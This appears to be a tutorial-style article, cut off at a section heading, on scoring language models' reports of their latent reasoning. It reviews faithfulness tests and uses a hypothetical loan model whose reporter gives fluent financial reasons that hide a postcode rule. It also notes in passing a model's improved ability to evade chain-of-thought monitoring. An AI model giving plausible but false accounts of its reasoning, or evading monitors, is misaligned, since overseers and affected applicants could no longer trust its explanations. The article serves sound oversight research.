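# Scoring a model's reports of its latent reasoning without ground truth

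## What a report of latent reasoning is and why it cannot be checked directly

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries out in hidden vectors instead of written words. Most models today work through problems in a written chain of thought, which people or other programs can read. A model that reasons latently leaves no such record. Users can still ask it how it reached an answer, and it will give a short report, but nobody can compare that report directly with the hidden steps. Researchers who want to score these reports have to rely on the model's behavior.

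### Reasoning that never becomes words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The top layer's output at the final position is called the last hidden state. Ordinarily, the model converts that state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and uses it as the next input. This can lose a good deal of information, because a single token replaces the whole vector.

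Latent reasoning skips the conversion. The model takes the last hidden state itself as its next input, repeats this several times, and only then goes back to writing. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop as

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_1, \dots, e_t\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $E(x)$ its tokens in vector form, $F_\theta$ the stack of layers and $h_t$ the hidden state after $t$ latent steps. The function $g$ either passes the state on unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After $K$ latent steps the model writes its answer, which can depend on the question and on all $K$ vectors.

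Two designs are standard in research. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduces one of them, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which switches between a "language mode" and a "latent mode". Its training starts from problems with written solutions, and each stage replaces one more written step with one or more latent steps.

The other design, *CODI* (Shen et al., 2025), trains a model jointly on a teacher task, in which it writes out its reasoning, and a student task, in which it reaches the answer through latent steps. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two task losses and a third loss that pulls the student's hidden activation at one key token towards the teacher's activation at the same token.

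Looped models do more latent computation by running some of their layers several times before they produce each token. In a four-layer example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, data that pass through layers 2 and 3 three times get eight layers of processing in all. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built two open models of this kind, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They contrast Ouro, which repeats computation inside its layer stack, with Coconut, which feeds a finished hidden state back in as a new input.

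### Whether deployed models reason this way

As of late November 2026, no public evidence shows that any widely deployed model reasons mainly in hidden vectors, though some deployed models seem to be moving slightly in that direction.

The case that drew most attention is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built Astra with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to Hashim (2026), *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the recurrence but said that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Outsiders have only his word for the figure, since OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail. The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evidently still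 writes a chain of thought as well, because OpenAI has tested its ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's worrying finding that the model is better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Inkling 2 Mini, an openly released model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, is better documented. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes tests on a research variant with an adjustable number of loops. Without any written reasoning, the variant's time horizon (roughly, the length of task it can manage) rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. Its chain of thought grew shorter as the loops increased and stayed legible. The released model still produces a lot of text, averaging about 152,000 output tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released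 Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), compared with about 110,000 for Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same overall score.

Models do not loop until the whole problem is done because, according to Astral Codex Ten, they learn written reasoning partly from the human reasoning in their training text, and developers cannot yet train them to do without it. The trend toward latent reasoning is clearer than its pace. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. What researchers know so far about fully latent reasoning comes from small models. Aswal and colleagues, for example, worked mainly with GPT-2 small, a model from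 2019.

### What counts as a report

A report describes in ordinary language how a model, called the target model, reached an answer. Whatever produces the report is the reporter. Usually the reporter is the target model itself, asked for the report after it has answered.

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the chain becomes part of its input, so changing the chain can change the answer. A report is written after the answer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, reviews the evidence and concludes that even a chain of thought is best treated as a partial interface to a process that runs mainly in hidden states, often useful and often unfaithful. Wang offers this as a default working hypothesis and allows for exceptions, such as systems whose answer has to pass through an explicit written plan. But if text that takes part in the computation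 can misdescribe it, text written afterwards is even less constrained to describe it accurately.

### The missing answer key

To check a model's report of its latent reasoning directly, a tester would need a correct verbal account of the hidden steps to compare it with. No such account exists, and none of the obvious substitutes is adequate.

The written solutions used in training do not establish what a model's latent steps contain. Coconut replaces particular sentences with latent vectors, but a vector need not hold what the deleted sentence held. Hao and colleagues explain that the training objective does not push a latent thought to compress the sentence it replaces, only to help predict the reasoning that follows. CODI stays closer to its written teacher, but matching the teacher at one key token constrains the result of the computation without determining the steps that produce it.

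Researchers can also try to decode the vectors by passing a latent thought through the model's output layer and seeing which tokens rank highest. With arithmetic problems, the intermediate results sometimes appear, and earlier work took this as a sign that the model was using its latent steps as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues ran the same probe on control models, including one that had gone through Coconut's training stages with learned filler tokens in place of the fed-back hidden state, so it had no latent loop. Its decoded tokens still matched the annotated intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. In every model they tested, the match between the order of the latent thoughts and the order of the written steps fell sharply with depth.

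Aswal and colleagues found much the same in a graph path-finding task, where Coconut's latent thoughts had seemed to hold several candidate routes at once and then settle on the right one. The filler-token control produced the same pattern, while a Coconut variant that kept the loop but had a disturbed training schedule produced the reverse. They conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". The experiments show that a readable number inside a vector is poor evidence that the model used it, though they cover only two tasks and small models and so do not show that decoding always misleads. A tester who scored reports against decoded vectors would be relying on an unverified answer key.

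Intervening on the vectors gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave Coconut and CODI models six latent steps, set one step at a time to zero, and recorded how often the final answer changed. They also traced how a disturbance at one step spread to later ones. In models that reason in text, each step mostly influenced the next, but in the latent models the influence often skipped intermediate steps, sometimes going straight from an early step to the last. A report of the form "first I did this, then that" may therefore describe a sequence that the hidden process does not have. In some tasks the latent steps barely matter. Where they do, an intervention can show that step three mattered, but not what it represented.

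There are also tools that turn vectors into prose. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, pair a module that converts a hidden vector into an English description with a second module that tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic trains both to make the rebuilt vector match the original. In audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context" where the model's visible reasoning did not mention a test, so it may well pick up something real. But no one compares the description with a known correct account at any stage, and a description could in principle contain enough information to rebuild the vector and still mislead a human reader. A model trained to decode its own latent steps has the same problem, because its output is more text that needs checking.

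### Faithful, plausible and consistent

Without an answer key, it is easy to reward a report for the wrong quality. We need to distinguish three terms, which a multiplication can illustrate. Suppose a model calculates 25 × 12 by multiplying 25 by 4 and tripling the result.

A report is faithful if it describes the process that in fact produced the answer. "I took four 25s and tripled them" is faithful.

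A report is plausible if it convinces a reader. Few readers would object to "I multiplied 25 by 10, multiplied 25 by 2, and added the two" as an account of how a model computed 25 × 12, because it gives the right total and many people learn that method at school. But in this case the model didn't compute the answer that way.

A reporter is consistent if it gives the same account of the same case each time, however the question is worded. If a model used some other method but describes the schoolbook method in reply to ten different phrasings, its reports are consistent but wrong.

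A faithful report can also seem implausible or inconsistent. A model might choose option B because B was the right answer to the previous five questions, and most readers would take a faithful report of that as a sign of a malfunction. A reporter could also mention the four 25s on one occasion and only the tripling on another, so that both reports are true but incomplete and look inconsistent with each other. Readers can quickly judge plausibility and testers can measure consistency, but neither group can observe faithfulness, which is what they want to know about.

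### A loan model with a known rule

Suppose a bank has a model that screens loan applications in six latent steps and prints one word, "approve" or "refuse". The model refuses every applicant from certain postcodes. It refuses other applicants only if their debts exceed 40 per cent of their annual income. The testers do not know these rules. They see only the applications, the printed words, and the reasons the model gives when they ask.

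Now imagine two reporters. The faithful one names the postcode whenever the postcode decided the case. The fluent but unfaithful one writes equally well and always gives a financial reason. Four applicants, each with an income of 40,000, show where the two differ:

| Applicant | Postcode | Debt | Debt / income | Decision | Faithful reporter | Fluent but unfaithful reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
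| A | listed | 10,000 | 25% | refuse | postcode | debts too high |
| B | not listed | 24,000 | 60% | refuse | debts too high | debts too high |
| C | not listed | 10,000 | 25% | approve | debts low enough | debts low enough |
| D | listed | 24,000 | 60% | refuse | postcode | debts too high |

The two reporters agree, correctly, on applicants from unlisted postcodes, so a tester who drew only those cases could not tell the reporters apart. The model refused applicant D because of the postcode, without checking the debts. But D's debts are high enough that the model would also have refused D from an unlisted postcode, so a report that blames the debts is false but looks entirely sound. Applicant A is more useful to testers if they think to compare A with C, whose finances are identical.

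The testers can run four tests on either reporter. First, they check whether the report fits the answer it is supposed to explain, since a reason for approving a loan cannot explain a refusal. Second, they ask for the same report in different words and count how often the reasons agree. Third, they give the report to an observer, either a person or another model, and see whether it helps the observer predict the loan model's answer after a change to the application, such as a new postcode. Fourth, they see whether the report helps the observer predict the loan model's decisions on later applicants.

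## Getting a report that can be tested

Before running the four tests, the bank's testers have to check that the latent steps affect the decisions at all, and then choose how to ask for the report. They also have to turn the report into claims that could prove false, and find out how much the model's decisions vary on their own.

### Step one: check that the latent steps matter

If a model would give the same answer without its latent steps, a report of those steps doesn't describe what decided the answer. Testers who can control the model's internals can check this by cutting the latent phase short. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this with Coconut and CODI models that normally take six latent steps. They forced each model to answer after zero to five steps and recorded how many steps it needed to settle on its usual answer. For comparison,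 they cut written reasoning short in the same way. The table gives the average percentage of steps each model needed.

| Task | Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug (school arithmetic) | GPT-2 small | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GSM8k-Aug (school arithmetic) | Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| ProsQA (logic) | GPT-2 small | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA (logic) | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
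| PrOntoQA (logic) | GPT-2 small | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

In the logic tasks, a model must decide whether something belongs to a category, given a long list of statements such as "every kerpus is a yumpus". The latent models almost never needed their latent steps for these tasks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer either immediately or after latent steps, so that both modes had the same training data. On the logic tasks, Coconut had the same accuracy in both modes, and CODI's two modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The advantage that earlier work attributed to latent reasoning on these tasks probably came from the training.

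Aswal and colleagues removed the latent steps and found the same split. Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on ProsQA, but from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic. They warn that a model may have several routes to an answer, so a step may have influenced the answer even if the model can reach that answer without it. On ProsQA, they could flip some of Coconut's answers by amplifying the parts of its latent states to which the answer was most sensitive. Removing the latent steps from the Coconut variant with a disturbed training schedule raised its arithmetic accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent, so those steps had been making its answers worse.

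Removing a single step has a milder effect. When Li and colleagues set one step to zero, several models' answers changed on 10 to 20 per cent or more of arithmetic questions, but mostly on under 10 per cent of common-sense questions.

Deletion can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may need latent vectors to answer correctly even if they needn't come from the problem it is solving. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested a system called RoT, which learns its latent steps from images of written solutions. Deleting or randomising the latent vectors cut its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left accuracy at 0.42. A report of how RoT reasoned about a particular problem would therefore have little to describe. A second system's latent codes contained recoverable reasoning, but its accuracy stayed close to 0.53 whatever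 Wei and colleagues did to them. Testers should therefore swap latent steps between problems as well as delete them.

*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, describes replacing the latent content with noise or with the latent content from a blank image or an example with a different answer. These replacements changed the accuracy of one model, UniVLR, by at most half a percentage point.

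Larger models may make more use of their latent steps. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), models with 8 and 14 billion parameters lost substantial accuracy on a set of math problems when the researchers added noise to the latent thoughts, replaced or reordered them, or allowed fewer of them. But Li and colleagues, who tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, found that stronger models changed their answers less often. Size alone doesn't show how much a model uses its latent steps, so testers have to check their own model on their own task.

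Testers who cannot reach the vectors can still edit the input. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, changed one statement in each of 405 ProsQA questions so that the correct answer switched from A to B, and confirmed each switch with a solver. They then measured how often the model followed the change:

$$\text{CFR} = \Pr(\text{model answers } B \text{ after the edit} \mid \text{model answered } A \text{ before it})$$

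This rate, called counterfactual responsiveness, was 72.5 per cent for a model that reasons in writing, 16.6 per cent for Coconut and 3.8 per cent for CODI. A model that keeps its old answer after the edit cannot have followed the chain of statements that a plausible report would contain. High accuracy does not guarantee high responsiveness. Over one stretch of training, Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent while its responsiveness fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent.

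The answer format may matter too. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the same arithmetic problems, one with two answer options and one that required the model to produce a number. As training went on, replacing the latent states with noise changed fewer answers in the two-option version and more in the other. The loan model prints one of two words, so its answers may also come to depend less on its latent states during training.

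Where the latent steps do matter, they may contain something the model could report. On GSM8k-Aug, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent step for a complete correct solution. They found one in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered cases, depending on the model. By comparison, the best of five solutions borrowed from other problems turned up in only 2 to 8 per cent. When the search could not take numbers from the question, the rate for correct solutions fell to between 8 and 17 per cent for three of the four models. In an earlier workshop version, they also found that Coconut's rate dropped from 99 per cent for two-step problems to 38 per cent for five-step ones, though they had few problems that long. These results are encouraging, but Aswal and colleagues found decodable numbers even in models without a latent loop, so the results do not provide the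 missing ground truth.

If the loan model fails this step, its decisions most likely come from the layers that process the application before the latent phase begins. A report might describe that computation correctly, but the testers should not score it as a report of the latent steps.

### Step two: choose how to ask

The studies in step one measured answers and vectors and did not depend on asking a model to explain itself, so we have to infer how the request affects the report mainly from what the reporter can use when it writes.

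| Way of asking | What the reporter can use besides the latent steps |
|---|---|
| Same conversation, after the answer | The question, the answer, and general knowledge of how people justify such answers |
| Same conversation, before the answer | The question and general knowledge |
| Fresh conversation, with the question and answer pasted in | The question, the answer, general knowledge and a new attempt at the problem, but no access to the original latent steps |
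| Question hidden | General knowledge, any trace of the question in the vectors, and the answer if the testers show it |

A model is most likely to report its latent reasoning accurately if it is asked in the same conversation, as long as the system keeps the latent vectors in memory after the answer. In a fresh conversation those vectors are gone. The model can solve the problem again and describe its new reasoning, which may reveal its habits but is not a report of the original run.

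A model that reports its reasoning after answering can invent a reason to fit the answer. Asking for the report first prevents this, but the report can then change the answer, as a chain of thought can. For example, a model deciding on a loan may refuse it because it has just written "the debts are too high". Testers who can copy the model's state at the end of the latent phase can avoid both problems by getting the answer from one copy and the report from the other.

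A reporter that can see the question can work out a textbook solution and present it as its own. Wei and colleagues built their system, CALR, around a reader that cannot see the question and has to recover both the answer and the reasoning from the latent vectors. This removes the easiest shortcut but not all of them, since the vectors may carry a compressed copy of the question that the reader can solve from scratch. Hiding the question from an ordinary model also puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for.

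A reporter with access to the vectors may not use them. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that pushed a model's hidden states towards a different stance on a political topic. Pushes of similar size changed the output far less during latent reasoning than during written reasoning, even though information about the task remained identifiable in the latent states. The researchers suspect that the change gets lost when the model switches from latent steps to words. Reporting on latent reasoning also requires turning latent states into words.

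Developers can train a model to put its latent thoughts into words. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) presents SELR, a model trained with one loss for its answer and another for a written chain of thought, both of which depend on its latent thoughts. But a trained reporter may still improve on the reasoning it is meant to report. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) used a separate decoder to turn latent thoughts into written solutions. In one configuration, the written solutions reached the right answer for 53.2 per cent of problems, while the model itself, using the same thoughts, got only 47.1 per cent right. The decoder was therefore right on at least 6 per cent of problems where the model was wrong. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a slightly inaccurate vector into a well-formed solution. This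 helps to solve problems, but it makes the written solution a less reliable report of the model's latent thoughts.

For the loan model, it makes sense to ask in the same conversation after the decision, as the bank's staff would. The testers can add a check borrowed from step one. They keep the application and decision fixed, swap in the latent steps from another applicant, and ask again. If the reasons stay the same across many such swaps, the reporter probably bases them on the application and decision alone.

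### Step three: turn the report into claims that can fail

The report "I weighed the whole file" fits any decision on any application, so no test result could count against it. The report "With debts a third lower I would have approved" specifies a change and a result, so testers can submit the changed application and check whether the model approves it.

Suppose the fluent but unfaithful reporter makes this second claim about all three refused applicants. For applicant B, cutting the debts by a third brings them from 24,000 to 16,000, exactly 40 per cent of income, and the model approves, so the claim holds. For applicant A, whose postcode is on the list, the model still refuses, so the claim fails. It also fails for applicant D, revealing an error that had gone undetected because of D's finances.

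Rewriting can also make a true report fail a test. Suppose the faithful reporter attributes the model's refusal of D to the postcode. A tester might rewrite this as "I would have approved D from an unlisted postcode", which fails because D's debts would still lead to a refusal. The tester has added the assumption that the postcode was the only reason. A better version is "I would have refused D even with no debts", which holds. It is safer to ask the reporter for its own predictions, or to give the rewriting to someone who has not seen how the model responds to changes.

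Before measuring any outcome, the testers should write down each claim, with the exact changed application, the predicted decision, the number of runs and the result that would count as failure. If they defined failure afterwards, they could choose between substantially different figures, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe's work shows. For each arithmetic step that they thought a latent vector encoded, Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three versions of the question, each with one relevant number changed, and predicted the new result at that position. They could verify a complete solution in 93 per cent of the cases that Coconut on GPT-2 small answered correctly if each step had to pass only one of its three checks, but in 67 per cent if each step had to pass all three.

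The list should include both changes that should alter the decision and changes that should not. Jin and colleagues tested Coconut late in its training with both kinds of edit on the same 345 questions. The model was right 96.81 per cent of the time when the edit left the correct answer unchanged and 20.87 per cent when the edit changed it. If the list included only edits that left the correct answer unchanged, a reporter that always predicted "my answer would have stayed the same" would score very well.

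### Step four: measure the model's own randomness

Because a language model normally chooses its tokens partly by chance, the same application can get different decisions on different runs. The testers should submit each original and each changed application many times and record the proportion of approvals. If the true rate is $p$ and they make $n$ runs, the standard error of their estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

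Suppose the model refuses applicant B in 18 of 20 runs. The estimated refusal rate is 90 per cent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which 100 runs would reduce to 3 points. If the model approves the version with lower debts in 14 of 20 runs, lowering the debts clearly had an effect. But an observer who predicts "approve" will be right in only about 70 per cent of runs, however good the report is.

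Randomness also affects step one. A model that refuses B 90 per cent of the time will decide differently across two independent runs 18 per cent of the time, since $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If the testers deleted a latent step in the second run and decisions changed at that rate, they would have learned nothing about the step. Li and colleagues guarded against this by turning randomness off where they could and controlling it elsewhere, for instance by fixing the random seed.

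Models differ in where randomness enters. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the common design, in which the model fills its latent positions deterministically and then writes its answer token by token. With this design, repeated runs on the same application share the same latent steps, so one report can reasonably cover them all. The system built by Ouali and colleagues starts each latent thought from random noise, so two runs can reach the same answer by different reasoning. Testers of such a system need to save the noise with each report so they can replay the run it describes.

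## Checking the report against the model's answer

The simplest of the bank's four tests needs no changed applications and no second request. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the report next to the answer and decides whether the report supports it. If $s_i$ is the judge's rating for case $i$, from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit), the reporter's score over $N$ cases is the average:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

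When a report ends in a definite result, such as the last line of a calculation, a program can replace the judge and compare that result with the model's answer.

Both loan reporters score 1 on all four applicants, because even the false reasons for A and D are reasons to refuse. With only two possible answers, a report often fits an applicant it wasn't written for. If the testers paired each applicant's decision with the reasons written for the other three, 6 of the 12 pairings would fit, because any reason for refusing supports any refusal. The testers should therefore publish a score for shuffled reports alongside the real one.

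### A model that decodes its own latent steps

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, presented at ICML 2026, reports the results of this test for SELR (Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning). SELR works in two passes. In the first, the model reads a question, sometimes with an image, runs a fixed number of latent steps as Coconut does, and writes its answer. In the second, the same model gets only the latent vectors and a request to write out the reasoning they contain. It does not see the question, the image or the answer.

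Each training example has a question, a written solution and a correct answer. The Answer Loss is high when the model, given the question and its latent vectors, assigns a low probability to the correct answer. The CoT Loss is high when the model, given the latent vectors alone, assigns a low probability to the written solution. In the simplest variant, training minimises the sum of the two:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_K) \;-\; \frac{1}{|r|}\log p(r \mid e_1, \dots, e_K)$$

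Here $x$ is the question with any image, $a$ the correct answer, $r$ the written solution, and $|a|$ and $|r|$ their lengths in tokens. The question appears only in the first term. In the other variants, the model trains in stages, learning to decode one latent vector at a time into the matching step of the solution. One variant samples all steps equally often, and another samples later steps more often.

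SELR's developers scored a 3-billion-parameter version that answers questions about images. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate from 0 to 1 how well the decoded text fit that version's answers to questions held back from training.

| SELR variant | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 0.448 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| Several stages, steps sampled equally | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.272 |
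| Several stages, later steps sampled more | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.240 |

The single-stage variant of SELR scored 0.210 on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with images, compared with 0.167 for Heima. Heima, a system from *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* (2025), compresses each stage of written reasoning into one token and uses separate language models to decode the tokens.

### Whether the score is a sign of faithfulness

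SELR's developers argue that the gap between correct and incorrect answers shows that the decoded text reflects genuine reasoning, since a generic justification written afterwards would not depend on whether the model answered correctly. They attribute SELR's lead over Heima to using the same parameters for reasoning and decoding.

Hiding the question and answer makes it harder to invent a justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model settles on it before writing any reasoning. Reasoning written after that point can fit the answer well without having contributed to it. In SELR's second pass, any fit between the report and the answer has to come through the latent vectors.

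But the training puts much of the question back into those vectors. The written solutions for the image questions consist of a summary that restates the question, a caption that describes the image, and the reasoning itself, so the CoT Loss rewards the model for storing the question and the image in its latent steps. GPT-4o rated how similar the best variant's decoded text was to the written solutions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The summaries scored 4.24, higher than the reasoning (3.42) and the captions (3.26).

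A more serious problem is that the CoT Loss teaches the model to reproduce a human-style solution, whatever its latent steps did. A decoder that always wrote the textbook solution would score 1 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, a much wider gap than SELR's, but its text would show nothing about how the model reached its answers. A faithful report of a wrong answer should usually contain the mistake and therefore fit the wrong answer. If so, the best variant's 0.240 on incorrect answers, the lowest of the three, is a bad sign. Difficulty could also contribute to the gap, since a hard question may lead to both a wrong answer and garbled decoded text.

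The lead over Heima is also smaller than it looks, because a model that answers more questions correctly gets a higher average fit even if its reports are no better. On MathVista, the single-stage SELR answered 65.1 per cent of the questions correctly and Heima 59.9 per cent. If correct answers raise the score there as much as they do on the held-back questions, by about 0.23, the difference in accuracy accounts for about 0.012 of SELR's lead of 0.043. Most of the lead remains, but GPT-4o gave both systems low scores for the fit between their decoded text and their answers.

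SELR's developers acknowledge these limits and give an example of a mismatch from a text-only version of the model. The problem asks how long a ship's return trip takes if it travels out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded text calculates 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but the model answered 2. The fit test detects this mismatch. If the model had answered 5, the test would have given the report full marks without showing that the model had used those three calculations.

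Swapping the latent steps makes the test more demanding. Ouali and colleagues changed one number in each of a set of arithmetic questions to make a "twin" with a different answer. For example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, but in a twin where Ann is 8, it is 19. The researchers ran the model on the twin, transferred the resulting latent steps to the original question, and checked whether the decoded text and the answer both matched the twin.

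| System | Decoded text shows the twin's values (%) | Answer follows the twin (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| FLaRe (their own system) | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |

Coconut's latent steps often contained values that its answers did not follow, while CODI's answers often followed latent steps whose values the decoding did not show. Coconut and CODI have no trained decoder, so the researchers could read only the top-ranked token at each step. FLaRe did much better. When its answer followed the twin, the decoded text showed the twin's values over 90 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence than a judge's rating, because the researchers changed the latent steps and saw both the answer and the decoded text change. It does not show whether the model used those values as the decoded text describes.

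### Self-consistency is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a more general objection. Most of the faithfulness tests researchers had proposed change a model's input or its written reasoning and compare its outputs, without examining its weights or hidden states. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say that the tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's outputs agree with one another, which they describe as "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness.

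Agreement between a model's answer and its explanation is not sufficient to show that the explanation is faithful, because the model could produce the two by different internal routes, perhaps without any shared parameters. Passing a test is also provisional. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tester to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours before the story breaks down. SELR's score is also a consistency test, since GPT-4o compares one output with another. SELR does use the same parameters for both outputs and decodes its text from the latent vectors, which is a closer connection than most explanations have. But the same parameters can carry out different computations when producing each output.

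If the existing tests all measured faithfulness, they should roughly agree. Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed each test on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Change | The model passes if | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
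|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the question | its explanation mentions them whenever they change the answer | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Suggest an answer | it keeps its answer or mentions the suggestion | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Cut the chain of thought short | its answer changes | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Replace the chain with dots | its answer changes | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Add a mistake to the chain | its answer changes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
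| Reword the start of the chain | it keeps its answer | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The results for Llama 2 7B range from 1 to 65 per cent. With 100 questions, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain this spread. GPT-2's scores depend more on how little it reacts to the changes than on its explanations, because it passes when a test rewards an unchanged answer and fails when a test expects a new one.

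All 11 models date from 2023 or earlier, and they answered directly or reasoned in text. The argument also applies to latent reasoning because it concerns what the tests compare, but the numerical results do not. The four tests that edit a written chain of thought do not apply either, because a latent reasoner has no such chain.

Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It hides different parts of the input, records how the probability of each output changes, and converts the effects into shares. If input $j$ has a share $c_j$ in the answer and $d_j$ in the explanation, the score is

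$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j d_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}}$$

Suppose the postcode accounts for 0.8 of applicant A's refusal, and debt and income for 0.1 each. If the shares for the postcode, debt and income in the unfaithful reporter's explanation are 0, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, it scores 0.17. A faithful reporter with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.99. Here CC-SHAP distinguishes two reporters that the fit test could not. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so testers could try it on a latent reasoner. But a reporter that used the postcode in order to hide it could also score well. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency.

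In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) use self-consistency checks to measure faithfulness. They ask a model for an explanation they can test, such as the smallest edit to a rejected résumé that would make the model accept it. They then submit the edited résumé in a new conversation. If the model accepts it, they count the explanation as faithful. If the model rejects it, they treat the result as less informative, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation.

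The two sides mean different things by "faithful". Madsen and colleagues allow that a model with no insight into its own workings could pass their check by imitating human behaviour well enough in both its answers and its explanations, and they would still call those explanations faithful. Their check can settle a claim about behaviour, such as "with this edit I would say yes", but not a description of latent steps, because different processes can produce the same behaviour.

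### Whether a faithful report has to fit

The claim that self-consistency is necessary also needs qualifying, because decoded text can describe the latent steps accurately and still fail the fit test. This would happen in the ship problem if the latent steps did calculate 3, 30 and 5, but the model then misread the result and wrote 2.

FLaRe's results suggest that such misreadings occur. After the first stage of training, its decoded solutions were right for 61.3 per cent of problems and its own answers for 55.3 per cent. In the second stage, Ouali and colleagues trained it to answer from latent thoughts generated as they would be in actual use. The figures rose to 62.6 and 59.1 per cent, narrowing the gap from 6 to 3.5 percentage points. Some of the earlier mismatches therefore probably arose because FLaRe failed to use a sound latent thought when answering, and the decoded text may have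 been right about that thought. Others may have come from the decoder's own corrections.

A judge can ask whether the reported reasoning supports the model's answer or whether it explains why the model gave that answer, and the rating depends on which question the judge asks. "I worked out 5 hours but wrote 2" explains the model's answer to the ship problem but does not justify it, so it will get a low rating on the first question and a high one on the second. A complete and faithful report only has to explain the answer. SELR's developers say their score measures "alignment" between the decoded text and the answer, which could mean either.

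Zhu and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a stricter definition. They call a model's thinking process faithful only if it is procedurally correct and altering it would change the answer. Under this definition, muddled reasoning cannot be faithful, so a poor fit always counts against it. But a bank that wants to know why its model made a bad decision needs an accurate description of the muddled reasoning behind it.

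Suppose the loan model approves applicant B by mistake, with debts at 60 per cent of income. One reporter writes, correctly, "the debts were over the limit, but I approved the loan anyway". Another invents the reason that "the income was high enough to cover the debts". A judge who checks whether the report supports the model's answer will prefer the invented reason. The testers should therefore keep reports that don't support the answer for the other tests instead of counting them as unfaithful, especially when the answer was wrong.

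## Asking for the same report in different words

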